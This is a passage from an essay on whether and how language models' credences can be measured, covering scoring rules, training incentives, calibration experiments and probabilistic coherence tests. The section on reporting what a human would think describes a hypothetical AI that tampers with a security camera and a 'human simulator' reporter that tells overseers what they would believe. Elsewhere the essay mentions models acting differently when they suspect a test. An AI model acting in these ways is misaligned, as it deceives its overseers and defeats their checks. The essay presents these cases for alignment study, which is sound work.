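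When v and w differ, the best report can differ from the forecaster's credence. Money may be worth twice as much to a farmer in a drought as in a wet year. If his credence in a drought is 0.5, his best report is 0.67. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, discuss a more extreme case from Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, in which a bookmaker will secretly swap all the money for forgeries if a fair coin lands heads. Someone who knows this has a credence of 0.5 in heads but won't bet on it at even odds. Under the scoring rule, v would be zero, and so would the best report.

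Outside stakes have a similar effect. A doctor who could be sued for missing a disease, but not for a false alarm, has a reason to report a high probability of disease whatever the hospital pays her.

### Dollars and yen

If someone knew how much more the farmer needs money in a drought, they could run the formula backwards and recover his credence. But nobody can determine that difference in need from his choices alone. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed why in 1990 with an example about currencies.

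Suppose the world could be in one of three states tomorrow, in which a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. A trader does not care which of three tickets she gets, each of which pays $1 in a different state. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the states equally likely, so she gives each a probability of 1/3.

An economist in Tokyo watches the same trader but keeps accounts in yen. On those accounts the tickets pay 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third, and the trader is indifferent among them. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, then

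100 P₁ = 125 P₂ = 150 P₃

so the probabilities are in the ratio 15 : 12 : 10. They must add up to 1, which makes them 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37, or about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The trader has made no new choices and changed none of her old ones. It does not help to prefer the simpler account, because each says that one currency has a constant value and the other does not.

The problem is not peculiar to currencies, as a short proof by Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, makes clear. Suppose that probabilities p(s) and a utility function u predict all of a person's choices. Take any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and multiply the utility of every prize in state s by p(s)/q(s). For any gamble f, which gives the prize f(s) in state s,

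Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

If we change the probabilities of the states and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate, every gamble keeps its expected utility, so the new probabilities predict the same choices. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane concluded that preferences determine only which states have probability zero. Even that requires assuming that people care what they win in every state, because someone who doesn't care what they win if they die may still believe they could die.

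Savage's theorem, which seemed to give each consistent person exactly one set of credences, therefore depends on the convention that prizes are worth the same in every state. Ramsey's coin example depends on it too. Someone who doesn't mind whether heads brings sun and tails brings snow, or the reverse, might have a credence of 1/3 in heads but care twice as much about the weather if the coin lands heads. Ramsey ruled this out by starting from a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person. Baccelli objects that this assumes what needs to be shown, because no pattern of choices shows that a proposition's truth doesn't matter to someone.

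Economists have looked for extra data that would restore a unique answer. In 1961 Jacques Drèze proposed studying people who can influence which state comes about, such as a householder who can make a fire less likely by taking care. Different bets then lead to different probabilities of fire, and one set of weights p(s)/q(s) has to fit all of them. If the probabilities vary enough, only one set fits. Baccelli extends this result to some people who have no such influence but depart from expected utility, for instance by judging every gamble by the most pessimistic of several probabilities. Both results assume that the weights do not vary from bet to bet. If a person maximises expected utility and cannot influence the outcome, their choices alone still do not determine their credences.

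In 2016, Edi Karni and David Schmeidler took another approach and allowed verbal reports as additional data. This is sensible for the trader, who can say whether she thinks in dollars or yen. It is less helpful for a language model, because the bets were supposed to check the model's written statements.

The problem could easily arise for a model that recommends treatments. Suppose its developers penalised a missed disease twice as heavily as a needless treatment. If the model recommends treatment about as readily as someone who has a credence of 0.67 that the patient has the disease and weighs both errors equally, it may have that credence, or it may have a credence of 0.5 and weigh a missed disease twice as heavily. The developers know what penalties they applied, which is more than anyone knows about the farmer, but they don't know whether the network's decisions weigh the two errors in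 the same proportion.

### When the offer changes the belief

Ramsey noted in 1926 that offering a bet may also change the belief it is meant to measure, just as introducing a charge to measure an electric field disturbs the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the interference problem and argue that it affects bets on almost anything.

Sometimes a bet affects the event it is about. A woman may be fairly confident of falling asleep tonight, but if she had money on it she might lie awake trying. In other cases, the offer of a bet is evidence about the event. A stranger who wants to bet against her favourite horse may have inside information. De Finetti's procedure, in which she names a price before learning which side she must take, does not remove this suspicion. She may think the bookmaker knows something but have no idea which outcome it favours. Her credence then stays the same, but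 she is reluctant to bet at the matching price.

According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, her willingness to bet on a proposition A roughly depends on

P(A would be true if she bet on it | she has the opportunity to bet).

This equals P(A) only if betting would not affect A and being offered the bet gives her no evidence about A. Otherwise the betting definition equates her credence in A with her credence in something else. If offers to sell her a bet on A make her doubt A, and offers to buy one from her make her more confident, there may be no price at which she would be willing to take both sides, and so no price to equate with her credence. When the bet is on her own action, she would take either side at many different prices. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if she goes running tomorrow. She would buy it for £90 and go running, or sell it for £90 and stay in bed, and she would also be willing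 to take either side at £50.

Bradley and Leitgeb reply that her credence after the offer is the one that matters for action, and her price does match it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the offer was meant to reveal her credence before it was made. Another defence compares her to a live wire with a circuit-breaker that cuts the current whenever a conductor touches the wire. She may have a disposition to bet at 0.7 that disappears whenever anyone tests it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive but are uneasy about dispositions that tests would disturb so regularly. Their unease seems justified, because the point of defining beliefs by bets was to make beliefs observable.

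An offer of a bet to a language model is part of the text from which the model computes its answer. Words such as "odds" and "stake" may bring in patterns from gambling forums that a clinical question would not. A model may also answer differently if the wording suggests a test. It may have learned to be more careful when someone is checking, which could change its report without changing its belief about the patient. Or the suspicion that it is being tested may be relevant evidence. A doctor who reads about chest pain in an exam is right to expect a rarer disease than she would in a clinic, because rare diseases come up more often in exams. A model that makes the same adjustment has changed its credence for a good reason, but the new credence is a poor guide to what it would think about a real patient.

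Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. A researcher can therefore present the same case with and without a bet, or with and without signs of a test, and measure how much difference the addition makes. Nobody can do this with a person, such as the woman with her horse. However, the comparison cannot recover a credence that the model had before anyone asked, because the network computes nothing about the patient until it receives a description.

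### Promised rewards and training rewards

Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that the first two conditions fail. A researcher can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering them a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. The researcher can offer a model the same choice, but the model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it could. They conclude that bets and scoring rules are ineffective for language models and that researchers should look for internal representations of truth.

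They are surely right about the dollar, but something else might serve as the prize. An agent repairing a program could bet on which of two files contains the fault and win an extra test run if it is right. The extra run is worth something to the agent if it has the goal of finishing the repair, but whether such agents have goals of their own is in dispute. We could infer what the agent believes from its choices only if we already had evidence about what it wants.

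A reward promised in a prompt is only more text, unlike a reward applied in training. Experimenters can name a scoring rule in the prompt, as one experiment did, and the model may respond as a person with that incentive would, because it has learned from text about such people. But nothing happens to the model afterwards, whether its forecast was good or bad.

A training reward affects the model by changing its parameters, whether or not the model wants the reward or knows that it exists. In the same way, breeding only the fastest greyhounds produces faster dogs even if no dog wants to win.

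Training changes the meaning of p in the derivation of the scoring rule. When the hospital pays the doctor, she gives the answer that she expects to bring the highest payment, so p is her credence. The training algorithm raises the average reward that the model's answers actually receive, so p is how often the event happens among training cases that the model does not tell apart. Suppose a network had an internal state corresponding to 90 per cent confidence, and its answers in that state were correct 60 per cent of the time. Enough training with the quadratic rule would lead it to write "60 per cent". The rule would have worked as intended without getting the model to disclose the 90 per cent.

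### What training rewards in practice

Pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule. The penalty for each token is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "yes" follows a certain passage in a share p of cases, and the model gives it a probability q, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. But the event being scored is the appearance of a word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true.

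Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining should still produce a kind of calibration. If a model systematically gave too much probability to the responses it rated likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the penalty, and training tends to find such easy improvements. They reproduce OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning. But multiple-choice questions are a favourable case, because the letter that follows a question in a published answer key is usually right, so a good forecast of the text is also a good forecast of the truth.

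A model can be calibrated in this sense and still make many false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should be expected to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The model has no pattern from which to work out an unfamiliar birthday, so it spreads its probability over many dates, and sampling picks one. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each date looked like a confident answer, and only the disagreement among them indicated how uncertain the model was.

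Later training and testing could teach models to express such uncertainty, but most tests discourage it. Under a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know". They describe models as "always in 'test-taking' mode" because developers try to do well on these tests.

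They suggest stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right should expect to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, for instance, a mistake costs 9 points. The proposal is meant to stop tests from encouraging bluffs, but it could also serve as a way of eliciting credences. If a model answers a question when the target is 0.5 and declines when it is 0.9, its credence in its answer would seem to lie between the two. That inference needs the same conditions as any other bet, and in particular it needs the points to matter to the model's choice.

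### A bonus for sounding confident

Human raters create another incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. To see what this does to a scoring rule, suppose that a model's reward is the quadratic payment plus a bonus of b times q, so that a higher stated probability earns a little more regardless of the facts. The bonus adds b to the derivative of the expected payment, which becomes 2(p − q) + b, so the best report is

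q = p + b/2

up to a maximum of 1. Here p can be a credence, if the reporter is choosing what to say, or a frequency, if training is shaping the report.

A reporter with credence 0.6 and a bonus of b = 0.2 does best to report 0.7, and so does a reporter with credence 0.7 and no bonus. The doctor who reads "70 per cent" cannot tell which of them reported it. The bonus doesn't have to be large, because reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 adds 0.02 to the first reporter's bonus and lowers the expected quadratic score by only 0.01.

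Checking the reports against the facts would not show whether the model reports its credences honestly. Suppose the disease is present in 60 per cent of the cases in which the model writes "70 per cent". The model might have accurate credences of 0.6 and exaggerate them, or it might honestly report credences of 0.7 that are too high. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to know the size of the bonus. No developer writes that down as a single number, because it is spread over the reactions of many raters and may be larger for some topics than for others.

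### Training with a proper scoring rule

The obvious remedy is to make the scoring rule part of the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a confidence q, using the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the best confidence is q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct.

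Without the first term, the reward would be −(q − c)², and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Even with the first term, this strategy would sometimes be better if the logarithmic rule replaced the quadratic one. An answer with an even chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

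Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared this model with a version trained only on whether its answers were correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

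| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and scoring rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and the quadratic rule, and adds the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

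It is harder to say whether this training reveals a belief or only produces a well-calibrated number. A low calibration error proves little by itself, since a model that was right 62 per cent of the time could achieve it by writing "62 per cent" after every answer. A better test is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the correctness-only model's stated confidence identifies the right one 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. For the model trained with the scoring rule, the figure is 69 per cent on HotpotQA and 68 per cent on the other sets. So the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over to new subjects, although the level of confidence was often wrong there.

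Some of this information also seems to have existed without the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues found that the average output probability of the tokens in the correctness-only model's answers picked out the right answer 72 per cent of the time, even though the model's written confidence contained no information about which answers were right. This favours the view that a scoring rule can teach a model to express information it already contains.

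Another comparison by Damani and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the first model's answers and predict whether they were correct. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, and it favoured the right answer 66 per cent of the time, almost as good as the model that reported on itself. The second model's forecast is not the first model's belief, just as a teacher's estimate of a pupil's chances is not the pupil's own confidence. A calibrated number that is sensitive to the quality of the answer can therefore come from something other than the answerer's credence. The self-reporting model had a clearer advantage on the other question sets, where the second model's figure fell to 58 per cent. Damani and colleagues hypothesise that the self-reporting model may benefit from using the same internal representations to answer and to judge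 its answer.

The model's confidences were not always coherent, either. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question on different runs, its confidences in them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, as they should, but often to more than 1 on unfamiliar question sets.

A useful experiment would add the bonus of 0.2q to this reward. If training worked as the formula predicts, the model's reports would rise by 0.1, though it would have learned nothing new about the questions. Anyone who equates the reports with beliefs would have to say that the model had become more confident about everything for no reason. It seems more natural to say that training had changed how the model reports. In that case, training without the bonus also shapes the reports, only in a direction we prefer, which may be all that matters to a hospital that wants accurate forecasts.

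### Reporting what a human would think

A proper scoring rule also needs someone to decide what happened. If the hospital trains a model on biopsy results, the best report is the probability of a positive biopsy, but if it trains the model on senior doctors' diagnoses, the best report is the probability that a senior doctor would diagnose the disease. The two probabilities differ where the doctors are wrong, which is where a more knowledgeable model would be most useful.

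In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The AI system that operates the vault considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The system would have to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but people watching the predicted video would see only a diamond.

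A natural solution is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train it on simple cases where they know the answer and hope that it will answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

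In every training case the people know what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the camera deceives people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the developers sometimes make mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator earns more reward because it reproduces the mistakes. A scoring rule for probabilities would not help, because both reporters could give perfectly calibrated probabilities on every question the developers can check.

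Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they counted any plausible way for a method to fail as a refutation. They did not argue that training would produce the human simulator, and they thought it quite plausible that a network would more naturally learn to translate. But several attempts to favour the translator have run into similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video.

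Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into a theorem. They prove that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Their causal diagram shows what the system observes, what its developers observe and what determines the reward. In their example, a system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which neither it nor the developers measured. The developers can reward answers only based on what they observe. A system that predicts how they would evaluate each answer can therefore earn the full reward however circumstances change, so no reward of this kind can exclude it.

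The theorem rules out only certainty. Such training might still produce honest systems nearly every time, and the theorem does not cover training that also examines a system's internal states. But it bears on proposals that rely on how a model generalises. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This may work, but no ideal evaluator is available in training to check the answers that matter most.

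Christiano and colleagues infer that the predictor knows about the tampering partly from its behaviour, since it could hardly forecast what a disabled camera would show if nothing in it registered that the camera was disabled. An interpretationist can therefore rely on the forecast and disregard the reporter. But to do this, the people at the vault would have to understand the plan well enough to see that the forecast depended on tampering, and they wanted a reporter because they could not understand the plan that well.

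## Studies that ask a model how confident it is

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in something is to ask it. Researchers usually do this in one of three ways. Keeling and Street illustrate them with the fact that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and take the number the model writes. She can ask "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and count the answers. If 40 of them name Fincher, she infers a credence of about 0.4 that he directed it. Or she can present the statement "Fincher directed Fight Club" with the question "True or False?" and read the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

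### Chance, settings and words

Keeling and Street object that even if a model has a credence, whether a single reported number matches it depends partly on chance in sampling. Researchers can address this by asking repeatedly, so it isn't a reason to give up on reports. If nearly all of a hundred runs produce numbers between 93 and 97, the spread hardly matters. Keeling and Street note that a person with a credence of 0.95 may also report slightly different numbers on different occasions. A researcher who can see the output probabilities doesn't need to repeat the question. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, averaged the five numbers a model was most likely to write, weighting each by its probability. In one case the model gave "95" a probability of 0.80, "90" a probability of 0.18, and three other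 numbers very small probabilities, and the average was 94.

Counting answers has a different weakness, because the counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature and top-p sampling. Top-p sampling chooses only from the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of p. Suppose the model gives "David" a probability of 0.4, "Sofia" 0.35 and "Quentin" 0.25. If the user sets p to 0.3, only "David" can be chosen, and the model names David Fincher on every run, even though the network hasn't changed. Keeling and Street would use the training temperature of 1 and a p of 1, which excludes no token. The frequencies then approach the probabilities the model learned in training.

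This repair removes the distortion but does not explain why the frequencies should match a credence. Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would guarantee a match. Their complaint is fair, because people do not answer this way. A woman who is 60 per cent sure that Fincher directed the film will name Fincher every time, since he is her best guess. Frequencies reveal credences only if the respondent gives each answer in proportion to its confidence in it. Pretraining encourages something like this for the next word of a text, but later training with rewards for correct answers encourages a model to give its best guess every time.

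A model's output probabilities apply to tokens, so it is hard to derive from them a credence in a proposition. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, other words for yes 0.10, "No" 0.08 and "Probably" 0.12, and spreads the last 0.10 over irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Its credence that Fincher directed the film could be 0.60 if only "Yes" counts, 0.70 if synonyms count too, or 0.70/0.78 (about 0.90) if we also ignore everything that means neither yes nor no.

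Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Counting only "Yes" is arbitrary, and if its synonyms are counted too, the probability of an irrelevant word like "triangle" still lowers the model's measured confidence that Fincher directed the film. The last rule ignores "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the proposition just as "Yes" does. It is unclear how to combine a 12 per cent chance of writing "Probably" with the degree of confidence that word conveys. The probabilities also change if the question becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and there is no obvious reason to prefer either wording. Multiple-choice questions make the arithmetic easier, but as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out, models have prior biases towards particular option labels, and the likeliest first token may not match the answer the model would go on to write.

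These objections show that no procedure automatically yields a credence. But an imperfect method may still produce a number that predicts whether the model is right or what it will do next, and experimenters can test both.

### Standing by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested both at once with a design from animal research. In the original experiments, a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a reward or leaves to start again. In Kumaran's version, a model first answers a question and, separately, rates its confidence in the answer, with no mention of a second stage. The model then sees its answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which sends the user "I don't know".

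Kumaran compared the ratings with the output probabilities of the answer options, after adjusting the probabilities to fit the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. The first experiments used four models that answered without reasoning beforehand, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher output probability 62 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For ratings on a ten-step verbal scale, the figure was only 53 to 65 per cent. But the ratings predicted whether the model would later stand by an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the output probabilities, the difference was about 2 points. Four reasoning models, tested on four sets of questions, showed the same pattern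 in their ratings, with a median difference of 16 points.

Some difference would appear even if the ratings were only estimates of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below 60, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, however badly it predicted the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the output probabilities could account for. 64 per cent of the time, the remainder still picked out the answer the model would stand by, but it picked out the right answer only 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that a reported confidence mainly expresses how ready the model is to commit to the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar division in four models. Their reported confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than output probabilities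 did, yet it improved predictions of when the models would abstain.

The subtraction does not fully rule out the simpler account. The model might form a poor estimate of its own correctness and use that estimate, errors included, both to write its rating and to decide whether to commit. The errors would then predict the decision but not whether the answer was right, which is roughly what Kumaran found. Kumaran's best evidence against this account is that, for some models and questions, the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Random errors would not explain that, but the median was close to chance.

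The simpler account, if correct, would help the case for treating the reports as evidence of belief. Ramsey's account ties belief to action, and people act on mistaken beliefs as readily as on true ones. Kumaran also allows that an estimate can be a kind of confidence without being accurate. But the decision to commit is a rather minimal action, since it is another short answer about the same question, with nothing at stake for the model. A habit of sounding sure about certain subjects could also raise both the rating and the rate of commitment. Decisions that differ more from the report, such as whether to order a treatment, would be a stricter test.

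### Thinking before reporting

In Kumaran's first experiments, the models could not reason before answering. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long a model reasoned before it gave an answer and a confidence. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. About half of the questions were mathematical, and most of the rest only required recalling a fact. When the model was about to stop reasoning early, their program added the word "Wait" and made it continue.

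Without reasoning, the model reported higher confidence in the right answer than in the wrong one in 56 per cent of random pairs. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, this rose to about 80 per cent. The model's accuracy also rose, from 41 to 63 per cent, but this does not explain the better reports, because on questions of fact the reports improved even though the answers did not. Its average confidence in right answers stayed near 95 per cent, while its average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80 per cent.

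Podolak and Verma compared these reports with a measure called semantic entropy. They asked each question ten times without reasoning, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely they were spread. If five answers to "Where was Charles Babbage born?" are Cambridge and two are London, the entropy is 0.86 bits. If all seven are the same, it is zero. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones 88 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling uses many more tokens than a single report, but when the model used a similar number for reasoning, its reports on questions of fact did almost as well, at 84 per cent against 89 for semantic entropy.

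Podolak and Verma infer that the model has no stored confidence that it can look up. They think it has to generate some of the alternatives first, and that the number it reports summarises what came up. In support, they showed that a second model could reconstruct very similar confidences from the reasoning text alone. Their inference goes a little too far. On questions of fact, confidences reported without any reasoning already picked out the right answer 66 per cent of the time. The ten quick answers used to calculate the semantic entropy also involved no reasoning, so the network's output probabilities must already contain a good deal of information about its uncertainty. The results support the narrower claim that this model could not put most of that information into a number in one step.

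Either way, the experiment complicates the idea that a question reveals a credence that already existed. A person who has never wondered where Babbage was born may think of Cambridge, then of London, and only then feel unsure. Her doubt is real even though the question produced it. If a model's confidence arises in the same way, reports given after long reasoning and after none may both be accurate, because they describe the model at different stages. Only experiments on activations can show whether the number also depends on a particular internal state.

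### Useful numbers and measured beliefs

A hospital that wants good forecasts can avoid most of these difficulties by correcting the model's numbers against its own records. If diagnoses to which the model gives "90 per cent" are right 70 per cent of the time, a clerk can replace every 90 with a 70. The doctors then receive calibrated numbers, but the model has not changed, and the clerk's correction is not one of its beliefs. Kumaran's output probabilities went through a correction of this kind. A perfectly honest report from a badly informed model, by contrast, would measure its belief well but be of little use to a patient.

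Some models now do well as forecasters. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidences with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester. Others had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A user can use these results to choose a model whose stated confidences deserve some trust, without forming any view about what it believes.

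Confidence estimates can be well calibrated and still have defects that matter for measuring belief. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a number is divisible by six should be at least 80 per cent sure that it is even. If she is less sure, a record of how often her answers are right might never show it. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that confidence estimates that looked well calibrated were lower for the logically easier of two questions 31 per cent of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these errors as frequent as before.

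### Testing whether reports fit together

Researchers can run checks of this kind without knowing the facts, because the laws of probability limit which of a model's answers are consistent with each other. Freedman and Toni assembled 517 debatable claims, for example that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They added the negation of each claim, a more specific version and a more general one. A more general claim covers more possibilities, so its probability cannot be lower than the original's, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. They used 117 of the claims to choose a wording for the question and tested seven models on the rest, averaging five reports for each statement.

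The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability in 58 per cent of cases and the more general claim a higher one in 72 per cent. The probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to more than 1.1 or less than 0.9 in 72 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, was off by that much in 59 per cent of pairs. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

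The scores for specific and general claims are somewhat too harsh. Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures, on the grounds that the two claims in each pair differ in probability. But models favour round numbers, and a model that writes "70%" for both claims has not broken any law of probability. A preference for round numbers does not excuse failures on the negation test.

More recent models have overcome some of these problems. *OptimismBench* (2026) shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "A and B" more probable than A alone in a set of English questions. But on questions where a larger cause should steadily raise or lower a probability, the same three models got the direction wrong about 30 per cent of the time. They may have learned the rule about "A and B" because it is a textbook example that appears all over the internet, without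 acquiring a generally coherent set of opinions.

Less familiar laws are therefore a better test. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance of having an infection, a 30 per cent chance of recovering within a week if infected, and an 80 per cent chance if not. It should then give the patient an overall chance of

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60

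of recovering within a week, and a report of 75 per cent would be incoherent. Among seven leading models, the degree of coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Longer reasoning was not associated with less incoherence. Where a model was persistently incoherent, the trouble lay with particular questions, and its answers to those questions were also more likely to be wrong.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) drew on de Finetti's football bets. They asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data and calculated the largest profit a competitor could guarantee by betting against the answers. The profit was larger when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase incoherence tenfold.

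What these tests can show depends on how the researcher asks the questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes two versions, one that starts a new chat for each question and one that presents all the questions together. The second is easier to pass, because a model that has just written "70%" for rain can subtract from 100 when the next question is about a dry day. Coherence across separate chats is more impressive, since the model cannot see its other answers. Even with separate chats, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing within a single role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

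### Predictable changes of mind

Another requirement concerns changes of belief over time. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.7 that a patient has a disease and is about to see a test result. A positive result would raise her credence to 0.9 and a negative one would lower it to 0.3. If she is coherent, she must think a positive result twice as likely as a negative one, since

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

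She may expect to change her mind, but she cannot expect her confidence to rise or fall on average. If she did, she should have adjusted it already. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' opinions behave like this while they reason. A second model read the reasoning and gave each step a belief score from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a line

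change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

across many questions. For a coherent reasoner, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, then between one question with a starting belief of 0.3 and another with 0.8, the belief in the second will on average rise by 0.05 more (or fall by 0.05 less). The models in effect talk themselves further into whatever they first thought.

He and colleagues ran six models on forecasting questions, disputes from an internet forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers, using three different sets of instructions. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations in which a model reasoned on its own. It averaged 0.04 per step for forecasts and 0.10 for the forum disputes. A larger M was associated with less accurate forecasts. Random mistakes in scoring the starting belief cannot explain a positive M, because a starting score that happens to be too high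 makes the later change look too low, which pushes M below zero.

However, the style of the reasoning might explain this. An argument that opens with "probably yes" and closes with "yes" would count as a change of belief even if the writer had only become less tentative in presenting the same view. He and colleagues don't deny this, since they use "belief" to mean the confidence the text expresses and leave internal belief aside. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracks a model's output probabilities for a set of answers as the model repeatedly answers the same question and rereads its own replies, so it doesn't need a second model to score the beliefs. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) also examine whether models' probabilistic beliefs are consistent with one another, and conclude that they are not consistently Bayesian.

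### What incoherence shows

These results don't show that models have no beliefs, because people fail many of the same tests and we still credit them with beliefs. According to the research that *Beyond Calibration* summarises, people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its negation add up to about 1. But when there are three or more possibilities, their probabilities usually add up to more than 1, and people also rate a hypothesis as more probable when someone spells out its parts. However, the models that Freedman and Toni tested often failed the test for a simple negation, which people mostly pass.

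If a model's reports of its confidence are incoherent, then some reports misstate its credences, or the credences violate the laws of probability, or both. Anyone who thinks the credences are coherent and the reports are inaccurate should be able to say what kind of error the reports contain. If the answers scatter around a stable value, averaging them will recover that value. But if they shift systematically with the wording, the average will mostly reflect which wordings the researcher chose.

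*Latent Coherence* finds that persistent incoherence is specific to particular questions. This suggests that a model may have a fairly settled opinion on one question but not on another, so it may be better to look for beliefs one question at a time than to ask whether models have them in general.

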